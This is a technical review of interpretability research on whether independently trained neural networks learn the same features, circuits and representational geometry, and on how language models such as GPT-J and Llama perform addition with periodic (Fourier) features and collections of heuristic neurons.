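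Gorton compares two features by rearranging the blocks of one as each rotation or flip would and keeping the highest similarity. Rotated copies of a feature therefore count as nearly identical. Grouping features by this measure produced clusters that largely match the families people had found by hand. Comparing blocks within a feature also shows its symmetry. A line feature matches itself after half a turn, while a curve feature does so only after a full turn.

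Gorton reports that the clusters are clearer than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary features were grouped by plain similarity, which treats two orientations of a curve as different. Some of the improvement may come from the similarity measure rather than the new autoencoder.

Erdogan and Lucic go further and give all orientations of an image the same features, with a separate matrix to restore the orientation. On artificial data with known features, this method found the features more reliably than ordinary autoencoders when features outnumbered dimensions, but it reproduced the activations less accurately. On the images of shapes, simple classifiers also worked better with its output than with the output of five alternatives, including group crosscoders. For curves, such a method could avoid having to decide how many detectors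 a circle of orientations contains, because it would treat them as one feature and a rotation.

Both methods need a researcher to specify the group in advance. Marchetti and colleagues can recover an unknown group, but only from networks designed for the purpose. They trained these networks on pairs of signals related by a hidden transformation, then reconstructed the group's multiplication table from the weights. The method worked for three groups of six or eight elements, and usually still worked when they added moderate noise to the signals.

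## Which features recur in independently trained networks

Universality, the third claim Olah and colleagues made in 2020, concerns what recurs across networks, and it can mean several things. Two networks might learn the same features, and they might also connect those features into the same circuits. Or they might share only their overall geometry, so that inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other, even if no individual neurons match.

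The addition networks show why these claims need separate tests. On a circle with frequency 14, the numbers closest to 0 are 8 and 105, but on a circle with frequency 35 they are 42 and 71. If two networks each used a different one of these circles, they would place different numbers close together, yet both could add by rotation. Conversely, a Clock and a Pizza can place the numbers on the same circle and then process them differently.

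### Matching neurons in image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues made one of the first systematic comparisons of single neurons in separately trained networks. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet from different random starting weights, using a design close to that of AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. The four networks performed almost identically, getting between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images right, and the researchers wanted to know whether they also worked alike.

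Neurons have no natural order, so the twelfth neuron in one network may not correspond to the twelfth in another. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between every neuron in a layer of one network and every neuron in the same layer of another, across all validation images and positions. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a neuron that always fires twice as strongly as another is still perfectly correlated with it.

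Some pairs of neurons in the first layer matched almost perfectly, but 17% of the neurons in that layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

A neuron can lack a partner in another network even when both networks represent the same things. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents faces with six neurons and another that uses five, which leaves one neuron unmatched. Curve detectors could cause a similar problem if one network's detectors respond to orientations halfway between those of another's. Every neuron would then have only a mediocre match, even though both families cover the same range of orientations.

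To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each neuron almost as well as the whole layer did. In the first layer, a good compromise between accuracy and simplicity used an average of 4.7. In these layers, small groups of neurons in the two networks therefore carried much the same information, divided differently among the neurons. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether these layers had learned different things or the fitted weights were bad.

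Correlation can also make two networks look more alike than they are. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur texture detector and a dog body detector are different features but would correlate strongly, because dogs have fur.

Olah and colleagues first established what a feature was in one network, then looked for it in others. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four classifiers with different designs. The same low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, so these detectors are not peculiar to one design or dataset. This approach can't show what proportion of features recur, because the search started from features the researchers already knew. They say they don't know whether the low-level features that recur are "the exception or the rule". The numbers from Li and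 colleagues suggest that recurring features are more likely to be found in early layers.

Artificial networks can also be compared with brains, which nobody designed. Neuroscientists believe that biological vision includes curve detectors, and some told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be worth looking for there too. Finding a feature in brains after it was discovered in artificial networks would be stronger evidence for universality. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a large network to predict how neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, respond to images. They compressed it into small models of individual neurons and examined how one of these detects dots. They also report strong compression for two other visual areas. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual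 Neurons Actually Work* reports a reduction from 60 million parameters to about 10,000 per neuron. V4 neurons encode "colors and textures and curves", as Cowley explains in WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, so the small models may allow a direct comparison with the curve circuits of InceptionV1. Similarities among the small models would be weaker evidence of recurrence, because any filters they share may come from the large network they learned from rather than from the brain.

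### Universal neurons in language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five copies of GPT2-medium, each with 98,304 neurons. The copies had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers chose this setting because it is the most favourable for finding matching neurons.

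They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five copies. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four results. With so many candidates, some fairly high correlations are inevitable, so they repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of that layer's neurons. The mixtures carry nearly the same information as the layer, but each one combines many neurons. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the excess correlation. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, against 0.2 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.6.

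Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. Only about 1.3% of neurons (1,253) qualified. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and about 4% in GPT2-small.

These few neurons are unusual in other ways. They are silent most of the time and occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one particular thing. The activations of the other neurons are closer to a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of the universal neurons into families:

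- The most common kind fires for one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.
- Some neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma.
- Others depend only on how far into the text the current token is.
- Some respond to grammar, such as plurals or negation, and others to subjects, such as medicine or places in Canada.

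A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and more than 80% of those universal at one checkpoint remained so at later ones. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so the models use them. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which may explain part of the increase.

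The five copies may share more than 1% of their features. Like one-to-one matching in image networks, the measure can miss a feature spread over several neurons, because no single neuron in another copy corresponds to it. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for describing most of what a language model does.

### Matching dictionaries of features

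One way around this problem is to train a sparse autoencoder on each of two networks and match the autoencoders' features instead of the networks' neurons. But the comparison then depends on the autoencoders as well as the networks, so the first thing to check is whether two autoencoders trained on the same network find the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that features often don't recur from one autoencoder to another. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The training text and its order were the same for both, and only their random starting weights differed.

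Each feature has a direction in activation space and a second vector that the autoencoder uses to measure how strongly the feature is present. For each kind of vector, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

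By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer, but about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are harder to interpret than the shared ones, but some are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary has a similarity of just 0.10 and responds to something unrelated. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might conclude that the network lacks this feature.

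Longer training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the features, the type Gorton used for InceptionV1, than with a newer type that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries of the older type had reported that more than 90% of features were shared. So the 42% applies to one particular way of dividing up the network's activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful decomposition but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

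These results imply that a low overlap between two networks' features may be weak evidence that the networks differ. If two dictionaries for one network share 42% of their features, an overlap of 40% between two separately trained networks is about the most to expect, even if the networks were identical. Training several autoencoders on each network would provide a baseline for how much overlap to expect.

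A high overlap can also be misleading. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, using a collection of autoencoders that had all started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed produced much of the agreement.

To match features across two networks, researchers can give both networks the same inputs and compare when the features fire. The angle between the features' vectors is meaningless here, because the vectors lie in different spaces with unrelated coordinates. Matching features by when they fire brings back the problem of fur and dogs, because features that fire together need not represent the same thing.

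### Shared circuits

To establish that two networks share a circuit, Olah and colleagues would want to find matching features in several successive layers of both and show that the weights between those features have the same structure. The test is demanding because misidentifying any feature can spoil the comparison of the weights.

The networks for modular addition and permutations come closest to passing this test, though only for the weak form of universality. Curve detectors also recur in other image classifiers, but their weights have been described in detail only in InceptionV1, so we don't know whether the other classifiers build them from tangents in the same way.

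A cruder test is to merge two whole networks. When Bökman and Kahl merged separately trained ResNet50s, accuracy fell sharply. The weights therefore differ in ways that matter, but this test cannot locate the differences, since many small mismatches could lower accuracy as much as a few entirely different circuits.

To find recurring patterns in how neurons in language models affect later parts of the network, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the logits, which approximates the neuron's effect on every token's score. Some neurons raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others alone. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a related group instead. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that raise scores become more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression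 neurons outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the networks divide the computation between their layers in the same way. But it covers only the last step, and two networks could use quite different methods to predict when a year is likely to come next.

One mechanism, the entropy neuron, controls how confident the model is. The clearest example has some of the largest weights in its network, yet hardly changes any token's logit directly. It works through the last step before the logits, which rescales the vector of activations to a standard length. Suppose the part of the vector that determines the logits has length 3, and the neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits. The total length is now 5, so rescaling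 the vector to length 1 reduces the useful part to 0.6, when it would have been 1 without the neuron. The logits move closer together, which makes the prediction less certain but keeps the ranking of the tokens the same.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values. The predictions became less certain, as expected, and the ranking of the correct token barely changed. They found a similar mechanism in GPT2-small, where the effect was stronger. But in some cases a higher activation made the predictions more certain, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

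Other neurons can switch off attention heads. A head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to copy. In GPT2-medium, most heads copy very little from the first token in the text, so attending to that token makes their output small. Gurnee and colleagues identified neurons that push a head's attention towards the first token. When they removed one such neuron's contribution to a head, the head attended less to that token and its output grew.

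These mechanisms are simple circuits in which one neuron acts on one later component. The researchers tested them by changing a neuron and measuring the result, which shows more than a correlation between activations would. They did not test whether the five copies build these neurons from the same earlier features.

### The geometry of representations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that the geometry of neural networks' representations becomes more alike as the networks improve. They suggest that because pictures and sentences are different records of the same world, networks trained on either approach a shared statistical model of it. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

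Huh and colleagues' main measure compares neighbours. For each input in a test set, they find the k other inputs whose activations are most similar in one network, then do the same in the other network. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over the inputs. With k set to ten, if the lists share four inputs on average, the score is 0.4. The measure doesn't require matching neurons, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons and receive different kinds of input. To compare an image classifier with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, and checked whether two pictures were neighbours in one network when their captions were neighbours in the other.

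Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also had more neighbours in common with vision models. More detailed captions increased this agreement between language and vision models.

The highest score between language and vision was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. With lists of ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance, but networks could reach it with little shared structure. Suppose two networks agreed only on how to sort the inputs into 16 equal categories, and chose neighbours at random within each category. Every input would have 63 possible neighbours, and the expected score would be 10/63, or about 0.16. The real networks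 surely don't work like this, but agreement on broad subject matter could account for the size of the score.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that does a single task. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. And training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At the optimum, the inner product of two activation vectors f(a) and f(b) is

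f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the observations occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. If a and b occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 8, or about 2.1. These probabilities belong to the events and not to the way someone records them. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, a network trained on pictures and a network trained on sentences must therefore end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant.

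Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Huh and colleagues suggest that the agreement is limited by how much information the two kinds of data share. They also expect convergence only in networks that do many tasks. A network that adds modulo 113 has one task and 56 interchangeable frequencies, so differences between such networks are not evidence against the hypothesis.

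### Correcting for the size of the networks

The more serious doubts concern the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some common scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One of these is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares all the similarities between inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. Let X and Y contain the activations of two networks, with one row for each input and the average of each column subtracted. In its simplest form,

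CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the similarities match exactly, apart from overall scale. One might expect unrelated networks to score zero. But XᵀY contains a number for every pair of neurons, and with a limited set of inputs, chance makes all of these numbers slightly different from zero. Squaring them and adding them up gives a positive total that grows with the number of neurons. For pure noise, with d neurons in each network and n inputs, the score works out at roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.5. Neurons in real networks are correlated with one another, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

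Deeper networks also have more chances to match by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 24-layer networks have 576.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by randomly pairing the pictures with the wrong captions and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, many times. The threshold t is the score that only about 5% of these shuffled versions exceed. The corrected score is (raw score − t)/(1 − t), or zero if the raw score is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

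They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models and calculated how closely each measure tracked the language models' ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all similarities) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Size therefore explains much of the trend in the global measures but not the trend in shared neighbours. The chance level for shared neighbours is much lower and doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared language models with video models, provided the video models were large enough. They propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. For example, a wolf might be slightly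 closer to a dog than a car is in one network and much closer in another, but the wolf is the dog's nearest neighbour in both.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap. That is a little too strong, since a correlation of 0.45 remains for CKA after the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the measures differ in more than scale. The neighbour score uses only the order of the distances, whereas CKA uses their sizes, so comparing the two doesn't by itself separate local from global agreement. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that weights only nearby inputs, and it showed no agreement after correction. This supports their view that the order matters more than the scale.

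Some agreement between networks may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that randomly initialized models were more similar to one another (CKA 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). One possible explanation is that random layers roughly preserve the similarities already present in their inputs, so networks that read the same text start out similar, and training then makes them less similar. This is a serious problem for comparisons between language models, but less so for comparisons between pictures and captions, where the inputs don't share these similarities.

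*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to dogs and also to distant foxes, it might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog or distant fox". The correlations are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is right. This question could remain open for two networks even if their geometry were identical. The paper suggests studying what a representation does in a task.

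In a 2015 model-stitching experiment described by Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, with a single trained layer between them to translate the activations. The combined network performed well even when one half came from a network trained on ImageNet and the other from one trained on photographs of places. The later layers could evidently use what the other network's early layers had computed, but this doesn't mean that the two networks had computed the same thing in the same way. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, in line with the pattern that Li and colleagues found for single neurons.

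## Whether language models add with the Fourier algorithm

Language models learn arithmetic from the sums in their training text, and few of those use a modulus such as 113. Ordinary addition is therefore the closest task in which to look for the small networks' algorithm.

Ordinary addition includes a modular problem, because the last digit of a sum is the sum of the two numbers' last digits modulo 10. A model can combine this digit with a rough estimate of the sum to get the exact answer. For 36 + 59, a last digit of 5 and an estimate of 92 give 95, since 85 and 105 are further from 92. The model's answers alone wouldn't show whether it finds the last digit by rotating around a circle with ten marks or by using a memorised table of one-digit sums.

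### Waves in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it then got 99.74% of unseen sums right. To see how the answer develops over the model's 48 layers, they applied the output weights to the activations of earlier layers, as though the model ended there. Between layers 20 and 30, these early answers were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

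They then took the Fourier transform of what each layer contributes to the logits of the possible answers. Slow waves raised the logits of answers of about the right size. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, the number of integers after which each wave repeats. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, the neurons in one layer raised the logits of all even numbers, a pattern with period 2. Waves that fit a whole number of times around a circle with ten marks can have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, so the model uses four of the five frequencies for addition modulo 10.

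To test whether the waves matter, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow ones (with periods longer than about 10.4) or the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the neuron layers or both:

| Removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neuron layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When the slow waves from the neuron layers were removed, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When the fast waves from the attention layers were removed, it was off by less than 6. In this model, the neuron layers mostly estimate the size of the sum and the attention layers mostly determine the last digit. As with the modular-addition networks, these tests don't show how the model combines the waves of the two inputs.

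The waves seem to come from pretraining, the initial training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the sums alone, from random weights, it reached only 94.44% accuracy. It had no prominent fast waves, and many of its answers were off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were pretrained and kept fixed. Pretrained embeddings already contain waves with the familiar periods.

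The absence of waves in the GPT-2 models trained from scratch is surprising, because the small networks learned waves this way. One difference is that ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, doesn't wrap around, so a network can approximate the sum by placing the numbers on a line. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, determines whether waves appear. When each number is a single token, as in the GPT-2 experiments, several strategies work, and the learned representation depends on the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights. The GPT-2 result may therefore not hold for other training set-ups.

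*Convergent Evolution* also finds that waves are universal in language models' number representations, but that only some training conditions make those representations linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum can tell classes of numbers apart. A peak in the spectrum is therefore weak evidence that later layers can use the wave.

Zhou and colleagues found much the same periods in two pretrained models, GPT-J (2021) and Phi-2 (2023), without further training, when they put four worked examples in the prompt. Most of these models' errors were multiples of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2), and all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were too. These errors are consistent with a model that gets the last digit right but estimates the size of the sum unreliably. But a person who forgets to carry can also be off by 10, so the errors are only weak evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations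 the researchers couldn't inspect, use the Fourier method.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) go further in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, claiming that language models add with the Clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024) without extra training. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, which has the simplest neurons.

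An adder of this kind needs size as well as remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore describe the activations for a number a as a weighted sum of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one period, this would be a helix, which goes around a circle while moving along a straight line as *a* increases. With four periods, there are four circles and one shared linear direction.

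To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activations with the fitted values for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. At the best layer, the results were:

| What they put in | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
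| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix produces about 86% of the full effect, and most of that comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine quantities to fit doesn't explain the result. But the helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. For multiplication by 1.5, it raised the logit by 5.16, while the nine directions with the most variation raised it by 6.65.

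Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J could add using a line alone. A straight line fitted its number representations very well (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers by adding their positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100. GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that tiny errors change the answer, whereas on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides.

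GPT-J does the addition at the equals sign. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to that position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, by contrast, attention did much of the computation for the last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then examined individual neurons in GPT-J. When they left only 4,587 neurons (about 1%) working normally and fixed the rest at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. They fitted the total input to each of these neurons with a 27-coefficient formula that combined linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance. The corresponding replacement in the modular-addition transformer barely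 reduced its performance.

The main gap in the evidence is the multiplication in the Clock's second step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the addition formulas for cosine and sine, but they couldn't isolate this computation. Their neuron formula already includes waves in a + b, so a good fit doesn't explain where those waves come from. In the layers that build the new helix, the neurons' inputs are mainly waves in a and waves in b, but small networks with the Pizza circuit also have neurons like this. The experiments therefore establish that GPT-J turns two helices into a third, but not that it does so with the Clock's multiplication. The fit was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think probably uses a modified algorithm.

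### A collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied much the same models and described their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They tested Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B (both from 2024), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, the answer can be read at the last position from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the layer) were enough for most of the model's performance on each operation.

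Many of these neurons fire in patterns a person can recognize. One fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, along with those of about 30 other numbers. Other neurons respond to an even first number, or to results with a particular remainder. No single neuron identifies the answer, but many of them each raise the right answer's logit slightly.

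Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to sort the neurons by rule. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the prompts where it contributed most and the prompts the rule covers met a threshold of 0.6. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. This lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts.

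They also tested whether the model made mistakes because it lacked rules for some prompts or because its rules promoted the right answer too weakly. The results supported the second explanation. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less in total.

Training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B show no late change of method. The rule-following neurons accumulated gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint.

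In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found another patchwork of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They used an auxiliary network to divide the model's computation into features, then traced how those features influenced one another as the model added 36 and 59. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. On another, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. Together, the two paths gave 95.

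The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature as an entry in a general table of one-digit sums.

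When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The traced paths contain no such step, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it adds.

### The same sum in both descriptions

With the helix, 36 + 59 becomes four rotations. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. The circle with period 2 gives an odd number, the circle with period 5 a multiple of 5, and the circle with period 100 the position of 95. If the model scores each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from the result on each circle, and gives all four circles equal weight, the scores are:

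| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, which is one reason the helix also needs a line. Even with the line, 85 and 105 are much easier to confuse with 95 than 94 and 96 are. This matches GPT-J's mistakes, since 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They attribute the errors to the step from the helix to the logits.

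The two paths in Claude have the same weakness. If the rough estimate drifts from 92 to 88, the nearest number ending in 5 becomes 85 instead of 95. A model that adds by rotation and one that uses a table would therefore make similar mistakes.

The two descriptions also overlap inside the model. A feature that fires when a number ends in 6 repeats every ten numbers, so its Fourier transform contains only a constant and waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A model that used only a table of last digits would therefore show these periods. Conversely, each neuron in a modular-addition network looks like a detector when studied alone, but together the neurons produce a wave in a + b.

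The researchers' methods also favour different descriptions. A dictionary of sparse features tends to divide a circle into separate pieces, as Gorton's autoencoder did with curve orientations. A fit with cosines can only represent a rule as a sum of waves, even if the rule has sharp edges. So periodic representations are compatible with neurons that detect patterns. Researchers still disagree about whether the detectors are independent rules or parts of a coordinated rotation.

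### A shared adder in Llama

The best evidence on that question comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles, so one might expect Llama to move around a circle of 12 months, as the small networks move around a circle with 113 marks.

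Llama adds ordinary numbers instead. When asked which month is six months after August, month 8, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the activations that carry the result, then copied the activations along these directions from one prompt to another. When they copied from the August question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 rather than a month. It sometimes output 114, presumably because the month question leaves the hundreds digit undetermined. Even for month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the result into an addition prompt gave the correct sum (30 for this example) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

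The sum appears in layer 18 as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but the circle of months appears at the answer position only in layers 22 to 25. Finding that a model represents something on a circle therefore doesn't show that it computes by moving around that circle.

Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's part in the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, and most of that drop came from sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which fires with its own period and writes to the cosine and sine directions of that period.

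Llama's neurons also make multiplication easier than ReLU neurons do. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smoothed ReLU and multiplies the result by the other. It can therefore directly multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. For the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons split a and b between the two sums in this way. In one of them, the first sum responds to times that are multiples of 5, such as 15:00, and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as six or eleven hours.

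The rules in this circuit are coordinated, although this neuron on its own looks like an entry in a table of remainders modulo 5. Each neuron in the group adds an arrow in the same plane, with a length that depends on its activation, and the arrows together point to the position of the sum. The group's 28 neurons are also too few to give each of the 100 pairs of last digits a separate entry in a table.

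For plain addition, however, both sums in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has already partly combined the two numbers before layer 18. The ablations leave every other layer working, so they don't show that the 28 neurons could add alone. Nikankin and colleagues found important neurons in 16 layers of a closely related model, and many of those may estimate size or convert the sum into an answer. The evidence favours a coordinated calculation with waves in layer 18, but it doesn't yet cover the whole path from inputs to answer.

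### Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

Feucht and colleagues bypassed the addition and changed Llama's answers by setting the waves of the sum directly. For the question of which month is four months after March, the sum is 7, so setting the waves to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on all their tasks, although they had to make the waves ten times their normal size. The result shows that later layers use these waves, but a lookup table could have produced the same waves.

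A better test would change the inputs, for example by moving the first number on the circle with period 10 from 6 to halfway between 6 and 7, a turn of 18°. If the model adds angles, the result should also turn by 18°, whatever the second number is. If it uses detectors with sharp edges, the result should stay near one digit and then jump to the next as the first number moves. Detectors with soft edges could blend the two digits and produce almost the same turn as adding angles, so the test would rule out only some kinds of table.

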